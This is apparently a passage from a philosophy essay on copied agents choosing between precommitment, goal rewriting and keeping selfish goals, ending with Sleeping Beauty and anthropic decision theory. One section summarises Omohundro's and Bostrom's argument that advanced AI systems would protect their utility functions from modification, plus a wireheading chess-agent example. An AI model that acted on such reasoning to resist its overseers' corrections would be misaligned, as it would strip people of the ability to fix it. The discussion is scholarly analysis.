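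Threats normally fail the test. Suppose two farmers share a lane, and one threatens to stop maintaining it if the other stops helping. If the threat doesn't work and he carries it out, he has no usable lane. If he had never made the threat, he would have maintained the lane alone, which he prefers. So he shouldn't carry it out, and if he knows this, he can't sincerely make the threat.

The chooser in the third version of the gift choice resembles the man with the failed threat more than the man with the harvest. It gets 0 if it carries out the plan, but it would have taken the 1 unit if the original had never adopted the plan, so it fails Gauthier's test.

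It also fails because the benefit in the gift choice comes from a different source than in his examples. The farmer gets help because his neighbour believes he will return it, and the toxin drinker gets her money because someone detects her intention. Both benefit from having the intention, but carrying it out leaves them worse off. In the gift choice, nobody reacts to what the original intends. All of the benefit comes from the act, and it goes to the other copy.

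Counting the whole lineage as the agent whose life should go well already gives the chooser a wider goal, because a selfish copy's own life doesn't include the other copy's pleasure. The plan would pass by that measure, since the two copies together get 2 units instead of 1.

#### The gamble that turned out badly

A defender of the plan might instead say that the chooser lost a fair gamble. Before the toss, each copy could expect 1 unit with the plan and only 1/2 without it. Gauthier used to accept this kind of defence. He held that if making a commitment was rational given what the agent knew at the time, carrying it out later was also rational, even if it had turned out badly.

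*Assure and Threaten* gives an example of two farmers that makes this view attractive. If neither farmer helps the other, the first gets 5. If they help each other, the first has a 0.8 chance of getting 8 and a 0.2 chance of getting 0, for an expected 6.4, so he would like to promise his help. His neighbour would turn down a promise to help only if the first farmer is lucky, because it has an expected value of 8 to the neighbour, who can get 9 by working alone. An unconditional promise would give the neighbour 10. So the first farmer gains by being able to promise help even in the case where he will regret it.

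Gauthier nevertheless gave up the view. An agent whose commitment has turned out badly now knows that making it was not to its advantage, which it didn't know at the time. Carrying out the commitment anyway would mean disregarding this knowledge. The unlucky farmer should therefore keep his labour to himself, and by the same reasoning the unlucky copy should keep its unit of pleasure.

The argument is weaker against the copies than against the farmer in one respect. The farmer has learned how the world turned out. The original always knew that some copy would be the chooser and would lose 1 unit by giving, so a copy's learning that it is the chooser reveals no mistake in the original's reasoning. But Gauthier's test depends on how the commitment turned out for the agent that carries it out, and the two cases are alike in that way.

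#### Policies that cover many choices

Gauthier offers a way to recover some of what this test rules out. An agent with a general policy should compare carrying it out with never having had it, rather than judge a single occasion alone. A firm may be right to retaliate against a rival's price cut, even at a loss, if a policy of retaliating leaves it better off overall.

Suppose, then, that the copies face ten gift choices, that a new coin toss decides which of them chooses each time, and that neither would give without the policy. If both keep the policy, the copy that chooses first can expect 9 units from the remaining nine rounds. If there had never been a policy, it would take 1 unit now and expect 4.5 later, for a total of 5.5, so giving passes the test.

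The policy can still fail for an unlucky copy. Suppose a copy is the chooser for the eighth time in the tenth and last round. If it gives again, it will end with 4 units, all from the two rounds in which the other copy was the chooser. Without the policy it would have had 8, and before the first toss it could have expected 5 without the policy. By Gauthier's standard, it therefore has no reason to give again.

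Resolute choice works best after duplication when the copies take turns, because each then gains from the plan as one person would. It is weakest in the single gift choice, where one copy makes the whole sacrifice. An original that accepts Gauthier's later view can't rely on that copy to give, and can't sincerely plan for it to do so.

### Does the original have any authority over its copies?

Hedden's time-slice view leads to a more general objection, which would apply even if the plan passed Gauthier's test. Builes, in *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief*, takes two principles from Hedden. Under *Synchronicity*, the attitudes an agent ought to have at one time don't depend directly on the attitudes it has at other times. Under *Impartiality*, an agent's beliefs about its own attitudes at other times should play the same role as its beliefs about other people's attitudes.

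Cases like copying partly motivate Hedden's view. It is hard to say who is the same person as whom after teletransportation or after one person splits into two, and he thinks agents shouldn't have to settle this before working out what to believe. If he is right, the chooser doesn't need to ask whether it is the original, and it should treat the original's plan as a fact about what someone wanted, just as it would treat anybody else's plan.

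DiGiovanni applies this to updateless choice. He agrees that an earlier self should bind a later one when it can and when doing so leads to a better result. But merely intending that a later self will do something neither binds that self nor obliges it to act. He compares this to endorsing a social norm, which doesn't give other people a duty to follow it.

Defenders of resolute choice often reply that the distinction makes agents waste resources. Gauthier imagines a version of the toxin puzzle in which a person can earn the million only by spending the night tied to a couch, with a tube in her mouth and a timer set to release the toxin. Presumably she would accept, but then deciding to drink the toxin and sleeping in her own bed must be better. DiGiovanni quotes a similar argument from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith about a stranded hitchhiker. A driver will rescue the hitchhiker only if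 the driver expects to be paid once they reach the city. If the hitchhiker would be willing to rig up a bomb that blows off his own arm unless he pays, the argument goes, he might as well skip the bomb and just pay.

DiGiovanni answers with a variation in which the hitchhiker is already safe in the city when he and the driver run into his mother, who cares about his survival as much as he does. The driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn five dollars. She has no reason to, because the rescue has already happened and burning the money can't bring it about. On the time-slice view, the rescued hitchhiker is in the same position as his mother.

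This answer shows that only someone who will in fact pay can use the less drastic method of intending to pay. A bomb gives the later self a reason to pay by that self's own standard, but a mere intention may not. The answer doesn't show that nobody can form an intention that will hold. DiGiovanni himself allows that it might be reasonable to convince oneself beforehand that updatelessness is rational. He worries that people will count on a commitment they haven't made, and so accept its downsides without getting its benefits.

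The chooser in the gift choice has an even better reason to refuse than the mother does. The mother shares her son's values and differs from him only in what she can still affect. The chooser can still produce the result the original wanted, but no longer wants it.

#### Replies for the resolute chooser

If following one's earlier decisions means taking orders from someone else, the problem extends far beyond copying. Nefsky and Tenenbaum, in *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy*, describe a person who decides at breakfast to have a particular burrito for lunch and buys it at noon. Her earlier self seems to be in control, which makes it unclear in what sense she is acting autonomously. It would be odd to conclude that she isn't, so a resolute chooser can say that following a plan is an ordinary part of being an agent.

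DiGiovanni's answer to cases like this is that usually either nothing relevant changes between making a decision and carrying it out, or the decision settles the later behaviour and leaves nothing to decide. The woman still wants the burrito at noon. In the gift choice, the chooser wants something different from what the original wanted, so the burrito example doesn't give resolute choice enough support.

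*Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) offers a narrower reply to Hedden. It argues that a theory of rationality needs at least one norm that connects different times, which is that agents should fill in the details of their partial plans. Someone who has decided to visit Paris in June, for example, should at some point decide how to get there. But this norm applies to an agent's own plans. It would help the original if the copy making the choice already counted the original's plan as its own, and Hedden's objection is that a selfish copy has no reason to do so.

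Gold (2021) comes closest to what the resolute chooser needs. She argues that when people face a temptation they planned to resist, either resisting or giving in can be instrumentally rational, depending on the unit of agency they identify with. Someone who identifies with her present self has reason to give in, and someone who identifies with the person extended over time has reason to resist. Gold says that showing people ought to resist requires a reason that isn't instrumental.

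Each copy can identify with the pair or with itself alone. Suppose it can either give the other copy 2 units or take 1 for itself. A copy that identifies with the pair gives, because the pair then gets 2 units instead of 1, while a copy that identifies only with itself takes, because it then gets 1 unit instead of 0. Neither is wrong about how to reach its ends, so the resolute chooser can defend its own choice but can't convince a selfish copy that taking is a mistake. An original that wants to be sure its successors will give has to make them identify with the pair, which is already close to changing their goals.

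None of this affects outside enforcement, which works even on a copy that rejects the original's authority, as long as someone can still collect the penalty after the copying.

### Is an agent that always acts for its copies still selfish?

The last two rows of the table are identical, so someone who watched only those three choices couldn't tell a selfish resolute agent from a copy-inclusive one, and might ask whether there is a difference.

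Economists often identify an agent's preferences with what it chooses. Verbeek mentions "revealed preference" theorems, which show how to reconstruct an agent's ranking from its choices among every possible set of options. On this approach, an agent that gives whenever giving does more for the copies reveals a preference for the copies' good. Its private wish to keep the unit affects the ranking only if it affects some choice.

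However, stable behaviour doesn't show that the tastes behind it are stable. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, give conditions under which the plans of consumers whose tastes change over time look exactly like those of a consumer with one unchanging utility function. Similarly, copies that always give might each have a selfish goal that the plan overrides.

Choices that the plan doesn't cover can distinguish a selfish resolute chooser from a copy-inclusive one. Suppose the plan is "if I can give 2 units to the other copy, I will". Just before the chooser decides, the experimenter unexpectedly offers to cancel the gift choice and give the chooser 1 unit instead. A copy-inclusive chooser refuses, because accepting would leave the pair 1 unit worse off. A selfish resolute chooser accepts, because its plan doesn't mention cancelling and its own goal favors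 taking the unit.

Vague plans leave similar gaps. Suppose the plan is only to give, and the chooser can either pass on the 2 units or spend 0.1 units of its own to turn the gift into 3. A selfish chooser passes on the 2 units, because it then keeps the 0.1. A copy-inclusive chooser spends the 0.1, since the pair then ends up with 2.9 units instead of 2.

The original can close these gaps by making the plan longer, or by telling the chooser to do whatever the original would have wanted in any unforeseen case. To follow that instruction, the chooser must know the original's ranking of outcomes and apply it everywhere. It is then hard to find a choice that reveals the chooser's selfish goal.

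Updateless choice starts from there, because a policy already covers every situation and the utility function used to evaluate it has no term for "me". In the table, the "selfish" updateless agent was selfish only in that a selfish original chose the weights.

One commenter on *SUDT* suggests that a similar ambiguity affects updating. An agent might refuse to sacrifice its own world in the coin example either because it updates on seeing heads or because it doesn't care about worlds it isn't in. The author agrees that the two descriptions recommend the same act there, but says their recommendations differ when an agent's decision determines whether it will exist to observe anything. In that case, the agent needs to put some value on outcomes without itself, and updating doesn't determine what that value should be. So it may be possible to tell a difference in goals from a difference in decision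 rules, but only by looking at a wide enough range of choices.

A resolute agent with a limited plan still acts on its selfish goal in any situation the plan doesn't cover. This is an advantage if the original wants its successors to help each other once and otherwise look after themselves, but a drawback if the original can't predict which choices they will face.

The original might also care how the choice feels to the copy that makes it. A resolute copy gives up something it still wants, while a copy with rewritten goals gives because it wants to and loses nothing by its own standard. If the resolute copy's disappointment amounts to a loss of 0.2 units, the average for the two successors falls from 1 to 0.9. An original that expects this should be willing to give up as much as 0.1 units per successor to have its goals rewritten instead, even though the gift would be the same.

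## The case for keeping selfish goals

If the original neither changes its goals nor commits its successors to a plan, both copies will be selfish, and the chooser will take its 1 unit. The original ranks that outcome below the gift, so a defender of unchanged goals has to explain why the original should accept it. The best-known argument for leaving one's goals alone comes from work on artificial agents, and it usually concerns a single agent that can alter itself.

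### Why agents protect their goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) predicted in *The basic AI drives* that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) makes the same argument in *The Superintelligent Will* under the name "goal-content integrity". The argument has four steps.

1. An agent judges every act open to it by the goals it has now, and changing its goals is one of those acts.
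2. What the agent does later will depend on the goals it has later.
3. A future self that still has the present goals will usually serve them better than a future self with different ones.
4. So the agent usually expects a change of goals to turn out badly by its present goals, which gives it a reason to prevent the change.

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his presentation of the paper, gives the example of an agent that loves books until an arsonist persuades it to burn them. Before the change, the agent judges the fires by its love of books. It protects its goals only because they affect what it will do, and needn't be attached to them or proud of them. Bostrom applies the argument only to final goals, which an agent has for their own sake, because new information will often give an agent good reason to change its subgoals.

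Step 3 includes the word "usually", and both authors list exceptions. Omohundro gives three. First, a system's utility function might refer to itself. For example, if it scored the total time for which the stored function has the value zero, the system would do best by altering the function. Second, a system might delete parts of its utility function that take up a lot of memory and that it never expects to use. Third, it might add a desire for retribution and reveal this to others to deter them.

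Omohundro credits the retribution case to Shulman. Suppose a thief can take 3 units from an agent, and the agent would lose 1 more by punishing him afterwards. An agent that cares only about its own good won't punish him, so he steals. If he can see that the agent wants revenge enough to give up that extra unit, he leaves it alone, and the agent is 3 units better off by its old goals.

Bostrom also includes storage costs, and he widens the other two exceptions. An agent might want to have certain goals, such as compassionate ones. It might also make honouring its agreements a final goal and let others verify this, so that they will deal with it. He adds that other people may have preferences about an agent's goals, which the agent could have reason to satisfy or frustrate. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality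 Thesis*, argue that an artificial agent might change its utility function to become better at cooperating, bargaining, making promises and threats, and resisting blackmail. This works only if others can at least partly observe the function and their choices influence it. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds changes made under pressure. A very poor system might accept payment for promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction.

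Duplication doesn't clearly fall under any of these exceptions. In the gift choice, nobody inspects the chooser's goals before deciding how to treat it, so it gains nothing by showing that its goals have changed. The other copy would like the chooser to be generous but has nothing to offer in return. Copies that lend each other tools, by contrast, would have something to gain by showing such a change. The original isn't short of memory, nobody is threatening it, and it wants pleasure rather than a particular kind of character.

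A footnote in Bostrom's article comes closer. An agent that follows evidential decision theory might believe that similar agents exist elsewhere and that its own choices are evidence about theirs. It might then adopt an altruistic goal towards them, because doing so would be evidence that they had done the same. Bostrom points out that it could get the same result by always acting as if it had the altruistic goal. But the original doesn't need evidence about what distant agents will do. It makes one change, which both copies inherit, and the change is worthwhile even though the chooser gets nothing in return for its gift.

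### Keeping the words or keeping the aim

Another of Bostrom's footnotes suggests that duplication may not need an exception. He notes that an agent may change how it represents a goal when it changes its ontology, its view of what kinds of things exist. Suppose an agent wants as many solid objects as possible on a shelf, where "solid" means "without any empty space inside". If it learns that atoms are mostly empty space, it will find that nothing fits that description. It would have to describe solid objects differently to keep wanting the same thing.

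The *wording* of a goal is the sentence or code that states it. The *aim* is how an agent with that goal ranks outcomes. An agent that changes its ontology may have to change the wording to keep the aim.

In most discussions of goal preservation, an agent that keeps the wording of its goal also keeps its aim. A paperclip maximiser that copies its goal word for word gets a successor that wants the same paperclips. A selfish agent can usually rely on the wording too, as long as nobody copies it, because "my pleasure" refers to the same person's pleasure today and tomorrow. Once there are two successors, the same words give them different aims, because each successor's "my pleasure" refers to its own.

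| What the original wants | What each copy wants if it inherits the same words | Words that keep the original's aim |
|---|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible | As many paperclips as possible | The same words |
| "My pleasure", where "my" covers both successors | Its own pleasure | "The pleasure of both successors" |
| "My pleasure", where "my" covers only the successor in the old body | Its own pleasure | "The pleasure of the successor in the old body" |

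Step 3 of the argument holds because a successor with the same aim will usually choose what the original would have wanted, while a successor whose goal only has the same wording may not. In the gift choice, an original that cares equally about both successors gets an average of 1/2 if it passes on the wording of its goal and 1 if it passes on its aim. The goal-preservation argument therefore supports rewriting the goal's wording, for the same reason as the instrumental argument does.

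An original that cares about only one successor gains even more from changing its goals before it is copied. Suppose it cares only about the successor in its old body, and a coin toss will decide which copy chooses. If both copies inherit the goal "my pleasure", the successor in the old body gets 1 unit when it chooses and nothing when the other copy does, for an expected 0.5 units. If both inherit the goal "the pleasure of the successor in the old body", that successor gets 1 unit when it chooses and 2 when the other copy does, for an expected 1.5 units. Changing the goal therefore gains this original 1 unit, twice as much as it gains an original that cares equally about both successors.

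Bostrom's remarks on duplicates fit impersonal goals better than selfish ones. He says that software agents that can easily duplicate themselves exactly may have little instrumental reason to preserve any one physical copy, and that keeping the same goals might be a key part of their survival. A paperclip maximiser can treat a second copy as a replacement for the first. A selfish agent wants its own pleasure for its own sake, so a duplicate that uses the same words but pursues a different person's pleasure is a poor replacement.

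### What a defender of unchanged goals can answer

A defender of selfish goals might identify a goal by its wording. The original and each copy want "that I have pleasure", so in this sense copying doesn't change the goal. But the wording doesn't determine how the original should rank outcomes in which two people remember being it. To apply step 1, the original still has to decide how much each successor's pleasure matters to it.

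The original agent might decide that neither successor is "me", like Armstrong's agent that counts only its present-moment self. It would then have no reason to rewrite its successors or to protect their selfishness. It would let a marketer rewrite both of them in exchange for 0.01 units of pleasure before the copying.

The original would have a better reason to refuse if it wanted its successors to be the kind of people who look after themselves, just as one of Bostrom's agents might want to be compassionate. If their staying selfish is worth more to the original than 1/2 unit per successor, it should decline a rewrite that affects only one gift choice. With six such choices ahead, the rewrite would add 3 units per successor, so the original should decline only if their staying selfish is worth more to it than that.

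The original could also have a selfish goal that is easier to satisfy. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what promoting a goal is. One candidate is that an act promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved. Suppose the original's goal is only to have some pleasure, however little. Whether the chooser takes or gives, exactly one of the two successors has some. For an original that cares equally about both, giving therefore promotes its goal no better than taking, so rewriting the goal doesn't help.

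The best reason for caution, if the original does want as much pleasure as possible, is that it might make a mistake. Omohundro warns that a subtle accidental change to a system's goals could affect its behaviour for its entire future. Suppose a rewrite has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, and that a failed rewrite would leave each successor 100 units worse off over its lifetime. The expected loss is 1 unit per successor. A successful rewrite adds 1/2 for each gift choice, so with a 99 per cent chance of success, the expected gain is 0.495 for one choice, 0.99 for two and 1.485 for three. The original should therefore keep its goals if it expects one or two gift choices and rewrite them if it expects three or more.

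This reason for caution supports either commitment or doing nothing over changing goals. If a penalty for taking is badly designed, the copies may make one bad choice, but they will keep their goals for the rest of their lives.

### What the formal results assume

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the goal-preservation argument into a mathematical model. Their agent acts in cycles. In each cycle it chooses an action and receives a percept, which is whatever information the environment sends back. The sequence of actions and percepts so far is the agent's history. A utility function *u* scores each history from 0 to 1, and the agent maximises the expected sum of these scores, giving less weight to later ones. If the agent can't modify itself, the value of taking action *a* after history *h* is

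*Q*(*h*, *a*) = E[*u*(*h*, *a*, *e*) + *γV*(*h*, *a*, *e*)]

Here *e* is the next percept, E stands for the expected value, *V* is the value of continuing from there, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the future.

Everitt and colleagues model self-modification by letting each action also select the agent's next policy or utility function. There is then more than one way to calculate *V*, depending on whether the agent assumes it will keep behaving as it does now and which utility function it uses to score the future. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates how the change will affect its behaviour and scores the future with its current utility function.

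One of their examples is a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose it would otherwise score 0.5 per step, and *γ* is 0.9. Continuing to play is then worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. If the agent would stop playing after the change, the future would be worth 10 under its new function but 0 under its current one. The agent therefore makes the change if it evaluates the future with the new function, and refuses if it uses the current one. An agent that wrongly expects to keep playing after the change might see no harm in it.

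Everitt and colleagues prove that a correctly designed agent essentially does not modify itself under any optimal policy. Earlier work had shown only that such an agent has at least one optimal policy under which it doesn't modify itself.

The theorem covers one agent with one history. After duplication, there are two histories with the same beginning, and the original's utility function doesn't define how to score the pair. If the function returns the latest reward, each copy can keep using it for its own rewards, but the original has to add weights before it can compare outcomes for both. Scoring the future by its current ranking then leads it to rewrite the goal in the gift choice.

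Everitt and colleagues also assume that neither the utility functions nor the percepts depend on the modification itself. This excludes anyone who would treat the agent differently because its goals had changed, such as the thief who fears revenge. But the model allows a chooser with rewritten goals that can't observe the other copy's pleasure, because utility may depend on the agent's own actions and its new utility function could assign value to the act of giving.

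In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask when an agent that uses updateless decision theory would want to modify itself. They say an agent at one moment "trusts" an agent at another if the first wouldn't prefer to modify the second, given the opportunity. The two needn't be stages of one continuing agent, so the definition can apply to an original and its copies.

Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. They assume that a policy's expected utility depends only on its outward behaviour once any self-modifications have taken effect. "Rewrite yourself so that you give" therefore has the same expected utility as "give". Every policy that involves self-modification has an equivalent that produces the same behaviour without it, so self-modification can never be strictly better.

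The resolute copy that regrets losing its unit is an exception to this assumption. It behaves just like a copy with rewritten goals, but the original scores the two differently if the resolute copy's disappointment counts as a loss.

Demski and colleagues find their simplest theorem unsatisfying because a single calculation settles every choice, leaving the agent no later decisions to trust. They also consider an agent that chooses one action at a time but still judges each action by its prior beliefs. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. In their example, someone offers the agent a red and a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks it to choose again. The agent gets $10 if it chooses green both times, $5 if it chooses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it chooses red, which would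 give it a reason to turn itself into an agent that selects whole policies.

One of their theorems for this second kind of agent assumes that such coordination failures don't occur. Another lets the agent reason about its later choices without knowing exactly what they will be, but allows each self-modification to change only one response. It also requires the agent to know, in effect, how good its best later action will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They describe all the results as preliminary sketches.

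All of these theorems assume a single utility function, *u*. If *u* is the average welfare of the two successors, both copies maximise it, and the original has no reason to change them. If each copy instead maximises its own pleasure, there is no single *u*, and in the gift choice the original would prefer to modify the chooser. The theorems therefore apply only to copies that already share an aim, and don't show that an agent should pass on a selfish goal unchanged.

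### Does rationality require an agent to keep its goals?

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject the claim that a rational agent will preserve its goals in order to achieve them. They distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to an end) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). The goal-preservation argument is about means, but they argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

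Suppose someone wants to run a marathon in spring but loses interest in January. If she doesn't train in February, she isn't neglecting the means to one of her goals, because the marathon is no longer one of them. She may have had no good reason to lose interest, but that would be a mistake in choosing her goals.

If Southan and colleagues are right, a defender of selfish goals can't object that means-rationality forbids the original to give them up. But their argument also makes it easier to justify leaving the goals unchanged. If the original stopped caring about its successors an hour before the copying, it might then have no goal that a rewrite would serve, and leaving both copies selfish would not be a mistake about means.

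The case for keeping selfish goals doesn't apply to an original that still cares about both successors. If it refuses an easy, safe rewrite of its goal, it gives up a way to get something it wants now. Its own goal hasn't changed, and the conflict arises only because the words that state that goal will mean something different to the copies.

A critic of the timing argument can make a similar point about deliberate changes of goal. The marathon runner lost her ambition without deciding to. If she had instead considered taking a pill to remove it, she would still have wanted to run a marathon while deciding, and she could have seen that the pill would make her less likely to run one.

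One commenter in the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* suspects that the dispute is only about words. By a "terminal goal" he means anything an entity cares about the way Gandhi cares about avoiding murder or a pure egoist cares about his own pleasure. An agent with such a goal will presumably resist changes that threaten it, whether or not rationality requires this. But an egoist who expects to be copied can't tell whether changing his goals is a threat until he knows whose pleasure counts as his own.

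### Is concern for oneself a tool?

According to the case for rewriting, an agent would exchange its selfishness for another goal if that goal worked better. A defender of selfish goals might reply that concern for oneself is more basic than that. *Self Matters* (Guillot and O'Brien 2023) argues for a version of this view.

Guillot and O'Brien imagine a trial in which one of ten participants has taken a new drug and the rest have taken a placebo. The scientists discover that the drug is very likely to paralyse whoever took it. If I'm one of the participants, I may feel sorry for that person, but if I learn that I took the drug, I feel a different kind of concern. Guillot and O'Brien think I have a reason for this concern because it will happen to me, and that the reason doesn't depend on my being useful for anything else.

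They are replying to the philosopher Kieran Setiya, who accepts that people react in this way but denies that "because it's me" is a reason. In his view, I can think of myself as "me" because I know about myself without needing to observe or infer. He sees no reason to care more about someone just because I know her in this way. I also act through myself, but Setiya thinks this gives me reason to value myself only as a means of getting things done. He explains the reaction by self-love instead. He thinks any person's humanity justifies loving her but doesn't require it, so I may love myself on the same grounds as I may love anyone else.

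Guillot and O'Brien answer that people don't normally relate to themselves as tools. Someone could use a paralysed hand as a tool by moving its fingers over a keyboard with her other hand. But someone typing in the ordinary way decides whether to type without first considering whether she is the best instrument for the job. She is the one who sets the ends and selects the means. Guillot and O'Brien argue that valuing anything presupposes valuing oneself as the valuer, much as an Olympic winner can't sensibly treasure her medal if she has no faith in the judges.

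This makes self-concern a basic part of being an agent, but Guillot and O'Brien distinguish it from egoism and selfishness. They follow the philosopher Richard Wollheim, who holds that self-concern means my future matters to me in a different way from yours, without having to matter more. If I insure my own house against fire and not yours, that doesn't mean I would rather see yours burn. Self-concern also doesn't have to aim at one's own well-being. A resistance fighter may care about her future as her own and still sacrifice her life to do what she thinks is right.

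The argument in *Self Matters* gives an original that is about to be copied little reason to refuse a rewrite. Suppose the original learns that one of its two copies will become paralysed. If it regards both copies as its own future, it has a first-personal reason to care what happens to each, and so to care whether the chooser gives. Since giving produces more pleasure, that reason supports the rewrite. If the original doesn't know whether both copies are its future, the argument won't help it find out.

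The argument helps a selfish chooser more after the copying. The chooser can then think of the 1 unit as *mine*, and if Guillot and O'Brien are right, that is a reason for special concern and not just a prejudice in favour of one of two identical people. But this doesn't show that its own 1 unit should outweigh 2 units for the other copy. Guillot and O'Brien add that anyone who understands self-concern can recognise it in others, so the chooser should also see that the 2 units would matter to the other copy in the same way.

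Setiya's view gives the chooser less support. If the chooser's humanity justifies its love for itself, the other copy's humanity justifies the same love for that copy. The chooser may still favour itself, but an original that makes its successors love each other as much as themselves replaces one permissible attitude with another.

A defender of selfish goals might still worry that rewriting them would destroy something essential to being an agent. But on Guillot and O'Brien's account, a copy with a lineage-wide goal can have all the self-concern that agency requires. It can care about losing its 1 unit as something that happens to *it*, and still prefer to give the other copy 2.

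## Do selfish agents who precommit act like average utilitarians?

An original that regards both copies as its own future still has to decide how to combine their pleasure. Adding and averaging both favour giving in the gift choice, because there are two successors whatever the chooser does. The methods can disagree only when the number of successors varies. For example, if a coin toss decides whether the original has one successor or two, and each successor gets 1 unit of pleasure, the total is higher with two successors but the average is the same.

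*Total utilitarians* want the greatest sum of welfare, and *average utilitarians* want the greatest welfare per person. One kind of selfish agent acts like an average utilitarian in one group of problems if it precommits, but precommitment alone doesn't explain why. People sometimes leave out these limits when they summarise Armstrong's work on copying.

### Sleeping Beauty and the incubator

In an *anthropic* problem, an agent must reason from the fact that it exists, often without knowing which of several identical agents it is. Armstrong's main example is Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday, toss a fair coin and wake her on Monday without telling her what day it is. If the coin landed heads, they never wake her again. If it landed tails, they erase her memory of Monday with a drug and wake her again on Tuesday. The two awakenings are like two copies, since Beauty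 can't tell which one she is in.

A variant that Armstrong takes from Bostrom leaves out the original. A machine called the incubator creates one person if a coin lands heads and two if it lands tails, and puts each in a separate, identical room. Nobody knows how many people there are.

*Halfers* think that someone who wakes up in one of these experiments should assign heads a probability of 1/2. They usually rely on the self-sampling assumption, under which an observer should reason as if she were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist in some "reference class", here the people in the experiment. Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake up, so she learns nothing new about the coin when she does. *Thirders* think the probability should be 1/3. They rely on the self-indication assumption, under which she should reason as if she were picked at random from all possible observers.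 She could be in three situations (heads on Monday, tails on Monday or tails on Tuesday), and thirders consider them equally likely.

Running the experiment many times doesn't decide between them. Suppose the incubator runs a million times and everybody guesses tails. About two-thirds of the people will be right, but the guess will be right in only about half the runs.

Armstrong therefore asks what people in these experiments should do, and takes no position on which probability is correct. Each time Beauty wakes up, someone offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and she has to decide the most she should pay for it. Under his answer, *anthropic decision theory*, the agent first works out which other decisions are linked to its own. It then chooses as if it controlled all of them at once, using the coin's ordinary probability of 1/2 for heads.

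### Three principles and the first prices

Armstrong also tries to derive the right prices from principles that people could accept without accepting his theory.

- *Diachronic consistency*: if an agent's later copies share its preferences, they will make the decisions it would have chosen for them in advance.
- *Irrelevant outside details*: facts outside the problem, such as whether there was an original before the copies, make no difference if they leave the available choices and what is at stake unchanged.
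- *Irrelevant inside details*: two problems call for the same decision if they have the same possible worlds, the same probabilities and the same linked decisions, and if each decision gives the agents the same utility in both.

His argument for the first principle is that if an agent's preferences will predictably change, someone could exploit it by selling it something now and buying it back for less later. An early version appears in *Anthropic Decision Theory III*, a forum post from November 2011. A commenter objected that Beauty may know things on waking that she didn't know on Sunday, so it makes sense for her to choose differently. The reply was to apply the principle to policies, since Beauty can decide on Sunday how her later self should respond to news.

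Suppose Beauty is a total utilitarian and the coupon costs £*x*. On heads, she buys one coupon and loses *x*. On tails, she buys two and gains 1 − *x* on each. On Sunday, the plan to buy is therefore worth

½(−*x*) + ½ × 2(1 − *x*) = 1 − (3/2)*x*

This is positive if *x* is below 2/3, so she should pay up to £2/3, or about 67p. Diachronic consistency implies that she will do so when she wakes up. The incubator case has no Beauty on Sunday to make a plan, but the second principle implies that adding her would change nothing, so the price is also £2/3. Beauty doesn't have to care about everyone to reach this price. An agent with a lineage-wide goal that adds up the copies' good also pays up to £2/3.

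An average utilitarian counts the tails gain only once, because each copy gains 1 − *x*, so the average is also 1 − *x*. If nobody else exists, the plan is worth ½(−*x*) + ½(1 − *x*) = ½ − *x*, and the highest price an average utilitarian would pay is ½.

Armstrong gives an example where it makes sense to average over one person's awakenings. Suppose Beauty takes her winnings and losses in chocolate, which she eats immediately, and the experimenters wake her once more a week later. Because of the drug, she remembers eating chocolate only once even if the coin landed tails, so she should average if what she values is remembered pleasure.

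Armstrong derived both prices using a probability of 1/2 for heads, although they look like the prices thirders and halfers would pay. The prices differ because the agents value different things.

### Why precommitment isn't enough for selfish copies

Now suppose each copy wants money only for herself. In the incubator, two selfish people would each want the £1. Armstrong accepts that diachronic consistency doesn't apply when their preferences differ in this way. They share no preference about who gets the money, so nobody could have used their shared preferences to make a plan for both.

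He therefore compared the selfish copies with average utilitarians. A selfish copy who buys the coupon ends up with −*x* on heads and 1 − *x* on tails, and an average utilitarian assigns these outcomes the same values. Both cases also have the same coin and number of people, and in both the people on tails must make the same decision. By the principle of irrelevant inside details, selfish copies should pay what average utilitarians pay, 1/2.

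The summary about selfish agents who precommit leaves this step out. It suggests that a selfish agent only has to keep a promise to itself, but the result also depends on the claim that two problems are the same in every way that matters. Someone who rejects that claim can accept everything Armstrong proves about utilitarians and still doubt the price he gives for selfish agents.

### The causal theorist's objection

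Under anthropic decision theory, a copy also treats linked decisions as if she controlled them. A causal decision theorist objects that a copy doesn't cause the other copy's purchase, so she shouldn't count its proceeds among the results of her choice. Armstrong replies that we can see the linked decision as a deal among the copies. Each does her part on the understanding that the others will do theirs, and because they are identical, no copy can break the deal alone.

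The reply is strongest where each copy gains from the others' cooperation. In the gift choice, for example, two selfish copies who set their policies before the toss both gain from a deal to give. But causal theorists think it can be rational to break an unenforced deal, so those who reject linked decisions have little reason to accept this deal. And for the coupon, selfish copies have nothing to trade, because neither gains or loses when the other buys.

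How much linking matters to the price also depends on which probability the agent uses. The table shows the highest price for each combination.

| Probability of heads | Purchases the agent counts | Total utilitarian | Average utilitarian | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | All linked ones | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/3 | Only her own | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1/2 | Only her own | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1/3 | All linked ones | 4/5 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

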